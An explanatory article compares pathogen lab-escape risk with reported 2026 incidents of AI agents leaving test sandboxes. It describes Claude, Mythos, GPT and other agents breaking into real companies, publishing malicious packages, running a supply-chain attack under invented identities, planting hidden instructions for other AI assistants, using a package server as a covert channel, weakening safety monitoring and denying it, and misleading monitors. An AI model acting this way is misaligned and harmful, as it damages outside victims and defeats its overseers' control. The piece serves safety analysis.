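Official estimates of the escape risk from a single building have differed far more. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape from a planned laboratory in Kansas at over 70% in 50 years, or about 2.4% a year. It later lowered the figure to 0.11% in 50 years, or about 0.0022% a year. The National Research Council committee criticized the lower estimate's treatment of dependencies and found its assumptions about human error overly optimistic.

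The release formula turns these rates into the following chances of at least one escape, assuming that laboratories fail independently.

| Rate per laboratory-year | 10 laboratories, 1 year | 10 laboratories, 10 years | 100 laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0022% (Kansas, later estimate) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.2% (undetected or unreported infections) | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.54% (all reported infections) | 5.3% | 42% | 99.5% |
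| 2.4% (Kansas, first estimate) | 22% | 91% | over 99.9% |

For ten laboratories over ten years, the estimated probability thus ranges from negligible to almost certain. If the 0.2% rate held for all 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in the worldwide count, about seven workers a year would leave their laboratories with an unnoticed or unreported infection. Most of them would infect no one else, because many of the pathogens spread poorly between people.

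The chance of a pandemic is even harder to estimate. Lipsitch and Galvani cite models in which one accidental influenza infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying this by the 0.2% chance of such an infection per laboratory-year gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, the range that Lipsitch and a colleague published for a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research* contrasts this range with an estimate by Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made bird flu more transmissible between mammals. He started from the same data but argued that his special precautions reduced the risk to one pandemic in 33 billion years. No amount of experience could confirm a rate that low, and the precautions would have to almost never fail together.

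### How well the comparison fits AI

The operators' mistakes have the clearest parallels in AI containment. A missing filter resembles a connection that someone forgot to close, and the scientist in Taipei was under time pressure that an engineer might also face. Laboratories can also lose track of what they hold. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold store on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus that were not listed in the inventory. A developer could lose track of an old checkpoint in the same way.

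Biology has had much longer to build institutions around such risks. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the strict regulations for research on dangerous viruses with the lack of similar rules to stop AI agents from escaping. RAND has proposed graded security levels for model weights, but biosafety levels are also backed by decades of accident reports and, in countries such as Canada, by licences that the state can withdraw. The contrast is weaker in countries where nobody inspects the laboratories.

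Accident rates from biological laboratories do not apply to AI systems. A small hole in a container may do no harm for years because a virus does not look for it, but an AI agent may test many possible ways out, and can do so faster than a person could. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's supplier knew about. The chance of an escape therefore depends partly on the agent's abilities and on what it is trying to do, so a good record with weaker models is little evidence that the next one will be contained. The closest equivalent in biology is theft by an insider, which accident rates also leave out. US investigators concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a biodefence researcher who had taken the bacteria from his own laboratory.

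After a release, a contagious virus finds new hosts and copies itself in them, whereas a large model needs expensive hardware to run. An agent that escapes without its weights is in some ways like the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. It can seriously damage whatever it reaches, but it stops once the developer cuts off its access to the model. Stolen weights can spread in perfect copies and are harder to trace than a virus. Quarantine worked in Beijing because the authorities could find the people who might be infected, but a stolen model causes no symptoms in the computers that run it, and its new owner can keep it secret.

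Stored pathogens and stored AI models can both be dangerous, but time affects them differently. The H1N1 influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so it had probably been frozen since then. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial released it. It mainly infected people under 21, who had never been exposed to such a virus. A stored AI model probably becomes less dangerous with age, because defenders will have newer models and will have fixed many of the flaws it could exploit.

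## Claude models in tests left connected to the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own tests. The test machines should have been sealed off, but they were accidentally left connected to the internet, and the models used that connection. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

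All four happened in security tests that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Anthropic had switched off the misuse filters, as testers often do. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the practice networks.

### The open connection

Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which noticed it until July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls were not configured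 for the tests and that the firm had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Irregular has also tested unreleased OpenAI models, so a mistake by one supplier can break containment for several developers.

The models could get online without defeating any barrier. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to reflect this, noting that the models did not "escape" by Anthropic's account. This was still a release, because the agents acted beyond the limits their operators had intended. The weights stayed where they were, and none of the models tried to copy itself.

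### Four break-ins

The incidents comprise seven runs, each with a single instance that worked for between about 10 and 34 hours.

The earliest incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The model gave its practice target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and entered a command to end the task, but the command failed because the operators had set it up wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other ways to reach the target, and eventually got into a machine belonging to a third party. A password it found there gave it full control. It collected more passwords, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal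 information. The run ended when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process.

The other three incidents date from April or later. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and came across a real company with nearly the same name. It noted that the website was real and attacked it anyway, downloading users' email addresses and chat histories and deleting an account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same company. Across the four runs, it obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious damage.

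Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that now worries Anthropic most. The model read that an employee of its fictional target regularly installed a particular software package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It finally found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

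The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic gave no date for this incident.

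The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down partway through the task because the operators had set the machine to run for only 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and tried to enter several systems near its original target. It got into one, where it downloaded files and inserted a script for remote control. Later it recognised a real company's name, said the company was outside the task and stopped.

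In every incident except the one with the package, the model had either lost its assigned target or failed to find the flag there. Anthropic later warned testers that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task, so a broken exercise makes an open internet connection more dangerous.

### How the failure stayed hidden

The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did) afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion.

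Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' escape. It halted its cyber tests the same day, had found three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts to save time. It overlooked a set of runs that had also been online, including the January incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

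Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to security. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic already knew about all four when this search began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents it as the way the company found them.

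The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic has missed another serious case. But it depends on one Claude model judging the records of other Claude models, which could share its blind spots. In a later replay, Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A separate check of recent internal tests found several more sandboxes with faulty settings. Models had used these faults but had not compromised any outside system.

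### The rate per run

The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, the release formula would give a 35% chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 runs and about a 99% chance over 100,000. Developers run these tests many thousands of times, so even this low rate would matter.

The risk in runs with an open connection must be higher than the average across all 141,006 runs, unless every run had one. Anthropic chose these runs because Claude could have obtained internet access, and it has not published how many were actually online. If one in a hundred was online, the six break-ins came from about 1,410 runs, a rate of 0.4%. If one in a thousand was, the rate was 4%. Adding the January run would not improve the estimate, because it came from the overlooked set, whose size is also unpublished.

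The six runs were not independent either. Four came from a single task, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real one, and the same mistake occurred in all four. The rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the operators choose and how many times they repeat a flawed one.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given the models false information about their surroundings, and they had pursued only their assigned task. Such tests normally include realistic details, so looking real was not proof that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

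By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, since they were based on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

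Much of the new evidence came from resampling experiments, in which researchers cut a transcript short, change something in it, and let the model continue many times. For example, they might add a clue that a website is real. If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated, such clues should make it attack less often.

The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to the malicious package. Signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the signs. The share in which it went ahead fell to zero only with an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those continuations the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

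Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Separate instances of the model, when shown each result from the run on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. But during the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

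Resampling suggests that the encouraging outcome in the July account, in which the research model stopped, was lucky. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

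Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, and it acted against the company's site in roughly two-thirds of the continuations with or without further proof. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and nearly all of those cases consisted of reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. In the original runs, the model had assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach under the right name.

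These experiments have limits. A model that resumes in the middle of an attack may continue partly because it can see the earlier steps. AI systems also simulated some of the replies the models received and graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal calculations for signs that their written reasoning hid doubts, and considers that evidence only weakly suggestive.

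### Whether sealed machines would have been enough

Anthropic acknowledges that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who goes further and argues that such tests need a true air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network.

The objection is right about the cause that was easiest to remove. But both companies thought they had sealed the machines, and a model that stops when it meets a real target is most useful when its operators wrongly believe the machines are sealed. Isolation can also fail without any mistake in the settings, as it did in OpenAI's case. A fully air-gapped test would also need the model's weights inside the sealed network, because an agent needs a connection to its model. If that network belonged to a partner, the developer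 would have another copy to guard.

The operators' share of the blame varies by incident. They are largely to blame for the January case, in which the model asked to stop eight times and a faulty command kept it going. The research model might also have stopped if it had been told it could. When Anthropic reran its transcript with permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Mythos 5's behavior is the best evidence of misalignment, because the model continued despite many signs that its surroundings were real.

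Better instructions would have helped even with Mythos 5, though perhaps only briefly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The run that produced the malicious package lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

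The misalignment resulted partly from a decision by Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks where it could score only by accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so the company released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

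Anthropic has not found a single root cause. It suspects that training may also have taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because in training they usually are. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training exercises, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website it was using was fake. The website was fake in those exercises, but the same habit becomes dangerous when an operator leaves an internet connection open.

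### Replications with newer models

To test whether newer models would behave the same way, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and added them to its pre-release tests. An AI auditor played the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, the flag was outside the permitted systems, so the model couldn't get it without breaking the rules. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario gave the model ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaching the boundary of its sandbox.

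| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but compared with older models they improved only at staying in the sandbox. In the capture-the-flag scenario they did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, so a model with a score in this range can still cause a serious incident. The sandbox results show that this behaviour also occurs outside security exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, although its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

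Whenever a model did serious harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but argued that the people it dealt with were bots. Everything was simulated, so the models were right to be suspicious, and nobody can tell from these runs how often they would do the same to real targets. The auditor also applies pressure that an ordinary test would not, which probably raises all the rates. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, though it also depends on how the auditor works.

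Anthropic also put newer models into the original transcripts at the points where the earlier ones had chosen to go ahead. Opus 5 always declined to continue with Mythos 5's plan for the package, but almost never declined to attack the research model's neighbouring systems. Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of the package cases and about 75% of the attack cases. A model can thus seem safe in one incident and fail in another that differs only in its details, so it is hard to certify a model from past accidents.

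In a simplified copy of the attack by OpenAI's models, none of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated victim. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of its runs. This suggests that flaws in training can make a model more likely to break out, though it does not show that such flaws caused the four real incidents.

### Outside review

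Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose own models and tests failed. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious case, but in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims. In September it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

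METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026, and its other reports on Anthropic from that autumn deal with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had far more access for that assessment, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's (2026) summary of its tests on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 also concerns the model's ability to do AI research. Until METR reports on the incidents, the September assessment remains the most detailed account of why the models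 went ahead.

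## The UK AI Security Institute incident and disclosures by other developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, connected its test machines to the internet on purpose, whereas Anthropic's were online by mistake. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's security tests used this connection to attack and deceive real people. Like Anthropic's case, this was a release, although AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that no model escaped from its sandbox.

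### Why the institute allowed internet access

AISI tests models to find out how much damage a skilled attacker could do with them. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without internet access may underestimate a model. Misuse filters can also hide a model's abilities. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release the model with too few safeguards. AISI therefore gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. It describes both choices as common practice in such evaluations.

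Together, these choices left little to stop an agent from attacking outsiders. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines (simulated computers) to keep them away from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out. But no similar barrier separated the agents from the rest of the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, found the lack of one the most surprising part of the case and called the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising".

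AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had two recent reasons to revisit it. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred one operator's identity. On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Cheating in a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases the model takes a route that its operators did not intend. AISI could also have limited the connection, since it says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

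### Results of the 122 runs

The evaluation compared an established practice network with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, starting on 25 July. According to OpenAI (2026), which had a model in the test, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and find a flag. The prompt named the networks they could attack and put several other systems off limits. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the prompt did not explain how they could use it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

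AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
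| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference in shares at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents used things that earlier agents had left online.

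About one run in twelve went out of bounds at AISI, where every run was online. The rate in Anthropic's July review was about one in 23,500, but that review included an unknown number of offline runs. AISI also counted lesser actions, such as registering accounts with outside services, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, AISI's figure suggests that the risk per run can be far higher with an open connection than Anthropic's average implies. At 21% per run, Mythos 5 would be slightly more likely than not to break its limits at least once in three runs.

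### An attack with invented identities

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its task and found a real project that it mistook for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes the mistake to coincidental matches, which led the agent to treat two unconnected developers as legitimate targets. The agent then tried to get malicious code into the project. This is a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches victims through software they trust.

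The agent first had to persuade the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. It set up accounts under invented names and used one to vouch for code it had submitted from another. It also sent emails under false names and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to post support from its second account a few minutes later so the comment would look independent. It also edited earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

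Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI considers the deception a by-product of persistent work on a difficult task. In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper knows that the other player wants to be let out. The maintainer had no such warning, but programmers routinely review strangers' code and can easily refuse it.

### Traces left for later agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Willison describes a message to the next agent that was disguised as an automatic notice and contained the false claim that the malicious change had been approved.

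In its one out-of-scope run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. It then tried to get around account restrictions and signed up with outside services. It also tried to make a server in its test environment, which held attack code, reachable from the internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

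Agents in separate sandboxes are not independent if they can all write to the same public website. Ending a run also does not remove what the agent has posted. AISI had to work with GitHub afterwards to clean up and notify the users the agents had contacted.

### How the institute found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent in the most serious run was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

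The response was fast once the alert came, but some of the activity had started as early as 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the runs in real time. It noticed the problem because one agent used a conspicuous tool, and an agent that had used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

People outside AISI did more to limit the damage. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, so the agent gained access only to that environment, and only briefly. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its account the next day.

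### Whether the agents broke the rules

AISI published the prompt, so outsiders can judge the instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. AISI partly accepts this. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had correct instructions for solving the task.

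A later experiment suggests how much a clearer rule would have helped. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on similar tasks, with other AI models simulating the internet. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The added sentence prevented most of the attacks but not all, so operators could not have relied on it alone.

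The same scenarios expose a weakness in how operators supervise such runs. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was available to answer, so the test software always replied that the model should proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, in some cases after recognising that the message was automatic. That reply is a standard default in evaluation software, and an operator who leaves it in place in effect never refuses a request.

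### What the agents believed

In August, AISI could not say when the agents had understood that they were affecting the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. It investigated further using simulated replies in place of the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so during long runs the software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. In the original run, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so a mistaken guess could pass from one stage of the run to the next. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue.

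With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Many of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were plainly bad. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. This one-sidedness matches the biased reasoning Anthropic found in its own incidents, and makes an honest mistake less plausible as the full explanation.

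The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Mythos 5's rate was between eight and nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and in the real incident its share of runs was about seven times as high. This similarity suggests that the gap between the two models does not come only from a few unlucky runs.

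The low rates for newer Claude models are harder to interpret because those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. GPT-6 Astra's result is complicated by the opposite suspicion, that nothing is real. It stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models also raised this idea outside tests, in 0.76% of internal work, which could be a large number of sessions at a company that runs agents all day.

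### Other break-ins during security tests

On 29 July, Irregular, the firm that had built the practice networks for Anthropic, told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI's models were supposed to be offline, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site, found credentials there and used them. Anthropic had alerted Irregular two days earlier, so OpenAI probably learned of the incident because Anthropic had searched its own records.

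Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. The operators had again apparently set up the test wrongly, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. In one case the model guessed passwords, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*. The models reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months, although the gap of about four months does not by itself show when Google found out.

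Google presented the problem as more than a matter of configuration. i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, on the importance of training powerful models "to behave responsibly".

On 5 August, a day after AISI's announcement, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and hacked an outside organisation during a security test run by an outside evaluator. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its own containment, its ability to detect such behaviour as it happened, and its procedure for approving weaker safeguards in tests. The evaluator may have made the mistake, but a developer that allows a test without the usual safeguards is also one of the operators.

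### Moonshot and Alibaba

On 6 August, the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a test environment that AISI had developed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, 2026). This case was separate from AISI's July incident. Frontier Security blamed insufficient controls in the model (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026), but *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) also describes a dispute over how the testers had configured the sandbox.

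Both explanations may be partly right. A joint British and American evaluation in July had found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models, so a model does not need the strongest hacking ability to get through a gap. Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, so anyone who runs a copy becomes its operator, and Moonshot cannot supervise them. In October the company said that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is one of the few precautions a developer can take before releasing a model's weights, though users may be able to train some of the ability back in.

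Alibaba's case arose during training rather than in a security test. Researchers at the company reported that ROME, a model meant to work as an agent, had opened a connection from the training system to an outside address and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. No one had instructed it to do either. As at AISI, general traffic monitoring caught the problem, in this case through alerts from Alibaba's firewall. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security fault or an intruder, and identified the agent as the cause only after matching the times of repeated alerts to the training records.

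### OpenAI's list of misbehaviour

OpenAI has published the longest list of such cases. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September version with nine reports of misaligned behaviour and three notices about larger incidents. The notices cover the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents involving DSEwiki and RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases by the 16th, most of them from May or June. Most were therefore published several months after they happened. Outsiders also found some activity themselves. In September, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, reported finding early hacking attempts by agents in the records of a public website scanner.

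The list cannot be used to rank companies, because the number of known cases depends on how many agents a company runs, how thoroughly it searches their records and how much it discloses. OpenAI looks worse on the list than companies that publish less.

On 20 October, ABC News reported two further cases, which concerned the monitoring itself. OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, much as GPT-6 Astra had treated an automatic reply as approval in AISI's simulations. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the agents might have been too persistent in their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

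## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident on OpenAI's list took place in July 2026, when agents in one of its security tests got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, unlike Anthropic's and AISI's test machines, which were already online when their agents misbehaved. OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

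The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI ran it with its misuse filters switched off. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt came from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and OpenAI let them study the agents' records.

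### A message board on the software server

Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to an internal server that downloaded packages from the internet and stored them. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet therefore shared an online server.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, traces the problem to training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. The agent tried to make the server fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file of its own on the server. On 12 May, an agent in another run left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it needed. The next day, more agents found such notes and began to write their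 own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. The server had become a covert channel in Lampson's sense, since it carried messages although OpenAI had intended it only for software.

By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to help them find a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. Some employees had therefore seen both behaviours behind the break-in more than six weeks before it happened.

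### Warnings before the break-in

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI does not explain their reasoning.

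As far as OpenAI's account shows, these employees did not yet know about the administrator rights and had no evidence of harm to anyone outside the company. But they knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and probing the network, which was already a failure of containment. If they had stopped the run, OpenAI would have lost some test results.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and scripts that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' logins. By 6 July, they had blocked the flaw that gave administrator rights, removed the shared login from new runs, reported the flaw to JFrog and brought a rebuilt server online. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July.

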